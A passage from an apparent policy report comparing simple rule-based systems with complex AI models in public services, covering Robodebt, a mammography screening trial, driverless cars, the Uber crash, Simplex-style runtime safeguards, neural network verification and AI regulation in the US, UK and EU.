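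Digital estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. The system grew from fewer than 800 rules to more than 6,200 by 1987. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that year that about half of the rules changed annually, or about a dozen every working day. They reported that the program was becoming steadily harder to change, and Digital was rebuilding it on a stricter plan to keep it maintainable.

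The rules were hard to understand as a whole, even though each one was readable, because they interacted. The program found every rule whose conditions matched the order so far, then chose one to apply. It chose partly by how recent the matching facts were and how many conditions each rule had. A new rule for a special cabinet could therefore be chosen over an old general rule without anyone editing the old one. Sculley and colleagues wrote that changing anything changes everything in learned models, and this is almost as true of a large rule set.

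Much of XCON's upkeep came from changes in Digital's products. A model trained on last year's orders would also have gone out of date, and might have proposed a machine that did not work. XCON therefore doesn't show that a learned model would have been cheaper, but it does show that a rule system is a simple baseline only while it is small. A public body that compares a learned model with "our existing rules" should count those rules and how many of them changed in the past year.

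Benefit law also pushes rule-based systems toward more rules. Robodebt already had some rules meant to allow for people's varied circumstances, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency should document which groups a compliance programme excludes and how the software excludes them. The advice is sound, but each exclusion adds a rule to maintain.

### Finding cancer on a mammogram

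For some jobs, no short list of rules is good enough. Breast screening is the clearest case, because a randomised trial has tested the complex system against ordinary practice. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned just under 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading supported by AI. The AI was a neural network that scored each examination for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, with the software's marks on suspicious areas.

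The figures below come from the trial's reports in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025) and *The Lancet* (2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, so they include the cancers that screening missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
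| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. A screening service that rejected the software to keep its system simple would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening for every 100,000 women.

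Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and 53 were invasive. Interval cancers are a better guide to what screening missed. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI was not worse by more than 20%, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers, and it has no results on deaths.

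The trial also took place in one part of Sweden, with one company's software and fairly experienced radiologists. A person read every image, so the trial provides no evidence for using the software on its own.

American hospitals had already spent years using simpler programs that marked suspicious spots on mammograms according to features that engineers had largely designed by hand. Constance Lehman and colleagues compared readings with and without these programs in a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and found that 4.1 cancers were detected per 1,000 women either way. Rudin exempts this kind of task from her argument for interpretable models, and the results support the exemption.

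### Cars without drivers

A driverless car has to recognise a child beside a parked van before it can apply any rule about children, and nobody has written rules that reliably recognise a child from camera images. The simple baseline is therefore a human driver. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs the largest American driverless taxi service, compared the company's cars with human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. The paper covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025.

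Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, though that figure is based on a small number of crashes. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common with Waymo's cars.

The researchers work for Waymo, the company they were assessing. Its crash reports are public because the American road safety regulator requires them, but the human figures need more judgement. Drivers don't report every minor crash to the police, so the team had to estimate the missing ones. Crashes that set off an airbag are harder to hide, and Waymo had far fewer of those too. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, looked at liability claims over 25.3 million miles and counted 2 for injury, where it would have expected 26 from human drivers.

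Deaths are too rare to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The US has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average human driving would have led to only 0.7 deaths over the distance Waymo's cars covered. The results also come from one company, in mostly mild weather and on ordinary streets rather than motorways, so a city should not use them to judge another company's cars.

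The comparison does not separate learned parts from written rules, since a car of this kind contains both. The part that decides where to steer, the planner, is where rules have done best. In 2023 Daniel Dauner and colleagues entered a very simple planner in a contest on nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. It follows the centre of the lane and sets its speed by a formula for following the car in front:

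acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d/g)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, g the gap to the car ahead and d the desired gap. A car travelling at 10 metres a second, with a target speed of 15, a desired gap of 17 metres and a maximum acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, speeds up very slightly when the real gap is 20 metres and brakes gently when it is 15. The planner tries 15 variations, combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates each a few seconds ahead and picks the one that scores best for safety and progress.

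The rule-based planner scored 93 out of 100 on the team's main test, while the best learned planner in the comparison scored 73. A version with a small learned addition won the contest. But the simulator gives every planner an accurate list of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, so the planners don't have to do the hard part of the job, which is detecting them.

The rule-based planner has since lost its lead. In 2024 a learned planner called PLUTO scored slightly higher, with the help of a final rule-based check on its choices. In 2025 researchers at Apple reported that a planner trained only by driving against copies of itself, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, had also outscored the earlier methods. There is reason to discount all these scores. In 2024 Marcel Hallgarten and colleagues built harder scenes in the same simulator, and neither the rule-based planners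 nor the learned ones could drive through them safely. Most of the nuPlan test was ordinary traffic, where a rule that keeps its lane and its distance does well.

### An explainable model that failed anyway

Rudin recommends a kind of model between a crude rule and a neural network, learned from data but open to inspection. Amsterdam tried one on welfare applications, and reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* published a detailed account in June 2025. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and choose them with fewer mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model with a readable curve for each input. It used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age.

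The first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. Leaving nationality out had not removed the bias, because other inputs can be correlated with it. The developers then reweighted the training data, which evened out the errors in tests on past cases.

In 2023 the city ran the model on real applications. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at picking applications worth investigating. The city abandoned it that November, after spending roughly half a million euros.

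The training data is the most likely cause. It held the results of about 3,400 past investigations, so it described people already selected for investigation, while the pilot covered new applicants. An interpretable model learns from such records just as faithfully as an opaque one. The developers could read each curve and see how the model used a person's assets, but the curves couldn't show them whether past investigations were a fair sample of applicants.

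Amsterdam's system was considerably more complicated than Robodebt but did far less harm. The city consulted welfare recipients (whose representatives opposed the project), measured the errors for different groups, tried the system on a limited scale and then stopped the project. Australia's department extended Robodebt to the whole country without properly evaluating its 2015 pilot. Only about 40% of people in the pilot had made contact, so most people could expect a debt calculated from averaged income.

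### What simplicity does not supply

Robodebt's rule was transparent, but that helped little because its aim was unlawful. The law required debts to be based on what people had earned in each fortnight, and the scheme used averages instead. A model that estimated fortnightly pay far more accurately would have produced fewer false debts, but there would still have been no legal authority to demand money on an estimate alone. Michigan's agency had a similar problem because it punished people for intentional wrongdoing without any evidence of intent.

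The system also needs the right data. The tax office's annual totals were accurate for collecting tax, but they didn't show what Dan earned in March. The benefits department could have obtained better data, as Centrelink did for Deanna Amato by asking her employer and her bank once it faced a court case. This was slower and needed staff, so the accurate system was the more complex one.

A route of appeal matters most to the person affected by a decision, and a readable rule is only part of it. To contest a decision, someone has to know that it exists, see the figures behind it, have time to answer before the agency takes the money, and reach a person who can change it. Amato had none of these until she found a lawyer. The burden of proof matters too, because an agency that can presume a debt has no reason to look for the payslips it would otherwise need to prove it.

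The Royal Commission recommended that where government automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review, the department's website should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended publishing significant first-level tribunal rulings on social security, which would have let a second claimant rely on the first one's win. A points score is easier to explain plainly than a neural network. The other measures depend on staff, law and money, and a department that buys a simple system to save on staff may well cut them first.

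## Can a simple safeguard contain a complex model?

An agency can sometimes run a complex system and a simple one together instead of choosing between them. The complex system does the work, and the simple one, which is small enough for engineers to check completely, takes over before harm occurs. This works best where instruments can measure how close the danger is, such as a car's distance from a wall. It is much weaker for a chatbot, because no instrument measures whether advice is wrong.

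### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with the example of sorting a list, where correct order is critical and speed is only desirable. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one. They can still let the fast program go first, as long as it can only rearrange items and not add, delete or change them. A short program then checks the result. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts it. The final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

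Controlling a vehicle is harder, because often no program can check whether a command is the right one. Sha's design, the Simplex architecture, makes an easier check: whether the vehicle could still recover after carrying out the command. A complex controller proposes each command, and a simple controller that engineers have proved safe is kept in reserve. The engineers also work out the recoverable region, the set of all states from which the simple controller can still prevent harm. Before each command takes effect, a monitor predicts the resulting state. If that state is inside the region, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

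Suppose a driverless shuttle is heading straight for a parked lorry. Its simple controller can only brake, at a = 5 metres per second squared, which stops the shuttle from speed v in a distance of v²/2a. From 20 metres per second (72 km/h), that is 40 metres. If d is the distance to the lorry, the recoverable region is every state in which

d ≥ v²/2a

The complex controller keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks each proposal for the next tenth of a second.

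| | Speed (m/s) | Distance to lorry (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20.0 | 43.00 | 40.00 | – |
| After one step of accelerating | 20.2 | 40.99 | 40.80 | Allow |
| After a second step | 20.4 | 38.96 | 41.62 | Refuse and brake |

The shuttle brakes from the state in the middle row and stops 19 centimetres from the lorry. The monitor allows only commands that leave the shuttle able to stop, so the shuttle cannot hit the lorry, whatever the complex controller proposes. The engineers have to check the formula, the brakes and the monitor, but not the neural network.

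The shuttle's reserve controller cannot steer or read road signs, and it doesn't need to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller in any Simplex system has to keep or restore safety, not match the advanced controller. But it must be independent. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. A monitor on the same computer as the planner fails both conditions if the computer freezes.

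### Aircraft, cars and factories

Sha's main example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable. The secondary controller counts as simple because engineers understand it thoroughly, even though its software is not short.

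Aviation engineers now call this approach runtime assurance, and the standards body ASTM International published a practice for it in 2017. The US Air Force has used a version on its F-16 fighters since 2014. A computer keeps predicting the path of an emergency climb and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the pilot hasn't pulled up by the last safe moment, the computer levels the wings, pulls up and hands control back. The pilot is the component that nobody can verify, because he or she may have fainted. Sha gives the similar example of a hospital pump that delivers morphine when the patient presses a button and must be safe however often the patient presses it.

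For cars, the best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. It extends the stopping-distance formula to a moving car in front. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½αρ² + (v + αρ)²/2b − w²/2B

where v is the car's own speed, w the speed of the car in front, and ρ the reaction time. During that time the car might accelerate by up to α. After it, the car brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1, α = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, the gap must be 56.5 metres. When the gap is smaller, the car has to brake, whatever its planner proposes.

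The proof holds only if the chosen values are right. If engineers assume the car in front brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the required gap falls to about 48 metres. The two-second rule gives 40 metres. A car with the strict setting would therefore leave more room than most drivers do, and other cars would keep cutting in and making it slow down.

Factories and power stations use trip systems, which measure a quantity such as pressure and shut the plant down when it passes a limit. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum's *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* describes Canadian nuclear rules that require safety systems to be fully separate from the systems that run the plant. Separation keeps the shutdown software small and prevents a fault in the control software from disabling it.

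A trip system can still be broken for a long time before anyone needs it. In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, overflowed because its gauge had stuck and the separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. Staff had not understood that the switch needed a padlock to hold it in its working position after a test. The vapour exploded and injured 43 people.

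### Proving things about the network itself

Engineers can also try to prove that a neural network will never break a stated rule, which is called formal verification. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input in a chosen set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how verification works and why it is hard. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is z = y₁ + y₂. A quick method that tracks the range of each number separately finds that y₁ and y₂ both lie between −2 and 2, which gives a range of −4 to 4 for z. But z equals 2x₁, so it actually lies between −2 and 2. If the rule is that z must stay below 3, the quick method cannot confirm that the network obeys the rule, even though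 it does.

Slower methods track how the numbers depend on one another, or split the problem into cases. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A verifier may have to consider both cases for every unit, or up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is quick for every network. Earlier tools had handled networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

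Katz and colleagues' tool ruled out many combinations without examining them. They tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. The ACAS X family of systems stores its advice in very large tables, and the prototype replaced these with 45 small networks of 300 units each. The researchers proved, for example, that the networks they checked always advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never give that advice if it is close and on a collision course.

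These networks have become easy to check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard set of 186 questions about them originally took from seconds to days each, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all 186, in under two minutes each. They proved that the network follows the rule in 139 cases, and in the other 47 they found an input that makes the network break it.

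Whether two aircraft miss each other depends on both the advice they receive and how they fly over the next minute, so a proof about one piece of advice does not show that they will. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) extended the proof to the whole encounter for two open-source systems modelled on early ACAS designs.

Today's tools can handle image networks with a few million parameters if the question is narrow. One set of questions in the 2026 competition is about whether any tiny change to a photograph's pixels could change the label that a network gives it. The two networks have 2.5 million and 3.8 million parameters. The proposers had removed the easiest questions, and the best tool answered 160 of the 200 in the set. The tools can handle larger networks if those networks have few inputs. The two best tools answered 20 of 21 questions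 about eight image-generating networks that have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters and take only five numbers as input. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, while large language models have billions.

Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a leading example that correctly labels 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs, and verification tools could prove that the label withstands tiny changes for 66.0% of the set. Ordinary networks correctly label more than 95%. The tools can also fail, and eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence. However, an AI programming agent wrote the second-place tool over two months under two researchers' direction, so verification should take less effort in future.

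Even a perfect verification tool could prove only properties that engineers can state precisely. They can state that an image's label must not change when its pixels change slightly, but nobody can write down the set of all images that show a person crossing a road at night.

### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crossing. A human operator sat in the driver's seat. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

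| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, in the car's path; holds back braking for one second |
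| 0.2 | 41 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of how she had moved, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a pedestrian crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software never braked harder than 7 metres per second squared, and if that was not enough to avoid a crash, it did not brake hard to soften the impact.

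A cruder rule, to brake for anything even partly in the lane, whatever it was, would have acted 1.5 seconds before impact. From the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, the car was then about 28 metres from the woman, and the stopping-distance formula gives about 27 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared. By 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained, which was too short to stop. Under the cruder rule, the car would have stopped in time or, because brakes take a moment to reach full force, hit her much more slowly.

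The Volvo had left the factory with emergency braking of roughly this kind, but it was switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The true benefit is less certain because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the real car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to react to pedestrians.

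The NTSB found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection, but it gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing causes. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely reviewed recordings from the operator-facing camera. After the crash, it put a second person back in the car and made Volvo's warnings and emergency braking available while the computer was driving.

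In Simplex terms, Uber's simple controller was a person, and nothing checked whether she was ready to take over.

### What the safeguard depends on

Uber had a measurable danger (an object in the lane) and a safe state (a stopped car). However, an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a benefits office cannot treat stopping payments as safe, because claimants may then be unable to pay their rent. A better fallback for the office would be to keep paying the last amount staff confirmed until someone reads the file.

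A hospital that uses a complex deterioration score can fall back on NEWS, a points score that nurses can add up by hand. Software can count missing inputs and switch to NEWS when there are too many. This check cannot detect inputs that are present and plausible but wrong, such as the redefined pay field in the benefits example. Nurses would also need to practise using the NEWS chart, or they would be slow with it when the software failed.

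The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the measurements behind it. If the road is wet and the shuttle can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5, it hits the lorry at 32 km/h. If the road is dry but the distance sensor reads 3 metres too long, it hits the lorry at 19 km/h. A second sensor of the same kind may share the fault, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours combining different kinds of sensor or method. A safeguard that can act forcefully on a bad reading may itself cause an accident, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

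Engineers can allow for such errors by making the rule more cautious, but this gives up some of what the complex system offers. If the shuttle's rule always assumes a wet road, it must allow 50 metres for stopping from 72 km/h instead of 40. If its sensor reaches only 40 metres, the rule has to hold the shuttle to 64 km/h even on dry roads, however good its planner is.

A more exact recoverable region reduces this loss but is harder to calculate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares ways to calculate it. Formulas worked out in advance need little computing but become over-cautious when the underlying proof covers only a small region. Calculating the region while the vehicle moves is less restrictive but may take too long on a small on-board computer. In *Synergistic Simplex*, the simple controller instead passes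 information to the complex one and so needs to take over less often. This adds a connection between the two, so engineers have to prove again that faults cannot spread across it.

### Chatbots and agents that serve the public

A chatbot that advises the public has no measurable safety limit, like a vehicle's stopping distance, that a simple monitor could check. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that New York City's chatbot for business owners had wrongly told them they could take a share of their workers' tips. The answer was as fluent as a correct one, so a monitor could not have caught the error by measuring the text. It would have had to apply the law on tips, and if a program could reliably check every such answer, the city would have little need for the chatbot.

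Limited permissions come closest to a Simplex safeguard because they restrict actions, which software can measure. Suppose the agent in the council's grants office can order payments, but a short ordinary program refuses any above £500 and any after the fortieth each day. The council can then lose at most £20,000 a day, whatever the agent does. The cap does not help an applicant whom the agent wrongly turns down.

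The office could limit what the system can tell people by writing 60 approved answers and letting the language model choose only a number from 1 to 60. The model might choose the wrong answer, but it could not invent a rule about eviction notices, and a lawyer could read all 60 answers in an afternoon. But applicants with unusual circumstances, who often most need a useful reply, would not get one.

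Formal verification can also help a little. Ladner and colleagues include two networks of about 4,000 parameters in the competition. One recognises when someone is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions that a chatbot should handle carefully. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a verifier tries to prove that the small network gives the right label to every point in a box around the original sentence and its rewordings. A council could put such a network in front of a chatbot and send a fixed answer whenever the network recognised one of these questions. But the proof does not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers, and a new wording may fall outside the box.

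Handing the conversation to a member of staff is the usual fallback for everything else. Simple rules can trigger it, such as a request for a person, a mention of suicide or a third attempt at the same question. If the office has 2,000 conversations a day and passes on 5% of them, at 15 minutes each, it needs 25 hours of staff time, or about four clerks. Passing on 20% would need about 15 clerks. An office with only four will be tempted to loosen the rules so that they trigger less often, much as Uber delayed its braking to avoid false alarms. Staff may also be unavailable when an applicant who faces eviction in the morning writes at midnight.

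## What do governments and safety standards ask of those who choose?

An agency that pays for a complex system may not also pay for a fallback or a test of something simpler unless it has to. Few official documents require either. The documents that most clearly advise trying an established method first are voluntary, while most binding ones require a comparison with current practice or no comparison.

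### Advice to operators of infrastructure

CISA and its eight partner agencies wrote their December 2025 guidance for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams and traffic signals. The guidance lists complexity as a risk in its own right, one that can endanger people or equipment and make troubleshooting harder. The agencies also warn that AI can couple actions more tightly and so make cascading failures more likely, which is close to Perrow's account of normal accidents. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They are less concerned about small predictive models, and give the example of a local controller that uses one to spot anomalies.

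Section 2.1 of the guidance, on the business case, comes closest to a rule that operators should consider simpler systems first. The agencies advise operators to ask whether AI suits the need better than other technologies, and whether an established capability would meet it, before pursuing something more complex and novel. They also advise operators to weigh security, performance, complexity, cost and safety, and to ask whether they have the capacity to maintain the system.

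The agencies' worked example doesn't follow this advice. In it, a hypothetical operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. The example lists the data the operator needs and requires false alarms to be rare, but it doesn't compare the AI with a fixed servicing schedule or a simple vibration alarm, either of which might meet part of the target.

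The advice on failsafes in section 4.2 is more concrete. The agencies say that adding AI to an existing control network inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, so operators' safety and emergency procedures should cover these failures and explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Elsewhere they recommend that operators set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, keep a way back to traditional automation or manual control, limit AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, and make sure staff keep their manual skills. The agencies state in their disclaimer that all of this is voluntary.

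### Functional safety and aircraft

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when needed, as a trip system must. Its standards require engineers to show that a safety function is reliable enough for the hazard it guards against. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers using AI inside a safety function, using a non-AI safety function to guard equipment that AI controls, and using AI to design safety functions. The second of these is the principle behind runtime assurance.

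The report's writers sort AI techniques into three classes, according to whether engineers can meet existing safety requirements with them:

| Class | Can engineers use existing functional-safety standards? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes, to develop and review the technique |
| II | Not fully, but they can identify extra methods that make up the difference |
| III | No, and they know of no set of methods that would |

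A short decision tree that an engineer can check branch by branch would probably fall in Class I, and a large language model in Class III. A small neural network could fall in Class II if engineers can prove enough about it with verification tools. The same model's class can therefore change as methods improve. The scheme also grades each use by how much the AI can affect safety, so a poorly understood model may be acceptable where other equipment fully contains it.

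Under this scheme, an engineer can see the extra work that complexity brings, because a Class II technique involves work that a Class I technique does not. But a technical report sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are writing a successor, TS 22440, whose three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. Even the finished requirements will bind a manufacturer only if a law, regulator or contract refers to them.

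Binding aviation rules indirectly favour simple systems. On large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. Under the usual software standard, developers also trace the code back to written requirements. They can do this for a braking formula, but not for an individual weight in a neural network.

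Regulators are gradually adapting these methods to machine learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service and is much harder to approve. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance the same year on systems that assist people or work alongside them, and left more autonomous ones for later. To cover remaining doubts about a model, EASA suggests, among other things, monitoring its output and handing over to a conventional backup. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The applicant still chooses the technique and has to show that the result is safe.

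### Government departments in Britain and America

The UK Government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, gives civil servants ten principles, the sixth of which is "You use the right tool for the job". Government Digital Service's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) describes advice on how to tell whether AI is that tool. Under the Playbook, officials should accept that a more established technology may sometimes solve the problem more easily. This is sensible, but it is only guidance. Some later advice, such as Government Communications' *The People Factor*, a guide to introducing generative AI, assumes that a team has already compared the tool with other options and chosen it.

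The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets firmer rules for American federal agencies. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes medical diagnosis, traffic control and the detection of benefit fraud. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces these practices and those in the Biden administration's earlier memo to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

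Before using high-impact AI, a federal agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment must state the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes" and the potential impacts of using or not using AI. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency therefore has to consider keeping its current non-AI process, but not a better non-AI option or a simpler model.

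The difference can be large. Suppose 4% of claims contain an overpayment, so a benefits office that checks 500 claims at random each month finds about 20. A vendor's boosted-tree model finds 130 with the same number of checks. The assessment would show that the model finds more than six times as many, but the office might never learn that a two-input regression, like the one in the earlier example, finds 125.

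OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the 2025 memo replaced, went slightly further. Where an agency could not quantify the benefit, its analysis was meant to show that AI suited the task better than alternative strategies. The 2025 memo does mildly favor simplicity elsewhere. It says that agencies' internal policies should aim, where possible, for models that need less data and less computing and are easier to explain.

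Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document the minimum practices, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year. Small, short pilots are exempt. The memo calls for a fail-safe only "when practicable". It also gives the public no rights, so a claimant cannot sue an agency for skipping the assessment.

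### Where the EU draws the line

The EU's AI Act binds both companies and public bodies, but it covers only systems that fit its definition of AI. The central test is whether a system infers from its inputs how to produce an output. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and Robodebt's income averaging was a rule of that kind.

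The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are meant to clarify the line between AI and other software, but they partly blur it. They exclude spreadsheets and database filters, and include expert systems that draw conclusions from specialists' knowledge by logical inference. In a passage about mathematical optimisation, they also exclude well-established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", and they treat long use as a sign that a method is too basic to count. But their examples of AI include fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. The benefits office's regression is both a well-established method and a fraud detector trained on past cases, so the office's lawyers could argue either that it is AI or that it isn't.

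OMB draws the line differently. Its memo excludes systems defined only by human-written rules, but no learned system is too simple to count. Applied to systems of the kinds described earlier, the two approaches give these results:

| Kind of system | EU guidelines | US memo |
|---|---|---|
| One written rule, like Robodebt's averaging | Outside | Outside |
| Thousands of expert rules, like XCON | Probably inside | Outside |
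| A logistic regression fitted to past cases | Unclear | Probably inside |
| Boosted trees, like eCARTv5 | Inside | Inside |

Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no clear logic behind the Commission's examples. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* criticises the Commission for excluding systems because their performance is simple. The Commission says the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition of an AI system means.

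The exclusion gives an agency a reason to choose written rules, because it then avoids the Act's duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight. During the drafting, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued that this would create loopholes and discourage advanced methods. Whether the incentive is harmful depends on the task. It will hardly affect breast screening, which no written rule can perform. It pushes agencies towards systems that are easier to check when a regression or a short rule predicts as well as anything else. It is strongest in benefit decisions, where rules are a real alternative and have already done great harm.

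The other effect is that harmful rule-based systems escape the duties altogether. In *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?*, Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues (2025) measured how often this might happen among 163 automated systems that state agencies in New South Wales were using or developing. From short descriptions, they judged whether each system posed a potentially elevated risk under the state's own framework and whether it was AI under the EU's definition. They could answer both questions for 113 systems.

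| | AI under the EU definition | Not AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated risk | 20 | 29 | 49 |
| No elevated risk | 30 | 34 | 64 |
| Total | 50 | 63 | 113 |

Of the 49 riskier systems, 29 fell outside the definition of AI. In this sample, whether a system counted as AI was not even a rough guide to its risk, since 40% of the AI systems and 46% of the others were in the riskier group. The classifications are rough. One researcher made them, and a second who rechecked the risk ratings of 34 systems agreed on only 18, although in most of the disagreements one of the two could not tell how risky the system was. The sample also leaves out the police. Still, the errors would have to be very lopsided for a law limited to AI to catch most of the riskier systems.

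Bello y Villarino and colleagues favour rules that cover all automated decision systems and grade them by risk. A Canadian federal directive already covers any automated system that officials use to make an administrative decision about someone. Rules this broad remove the incentive to avoid AI, but they also remove an incentive to keep a system simple, unless the duties are lighter for systems that are easier to check.

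### The timetable, and the law that already applies

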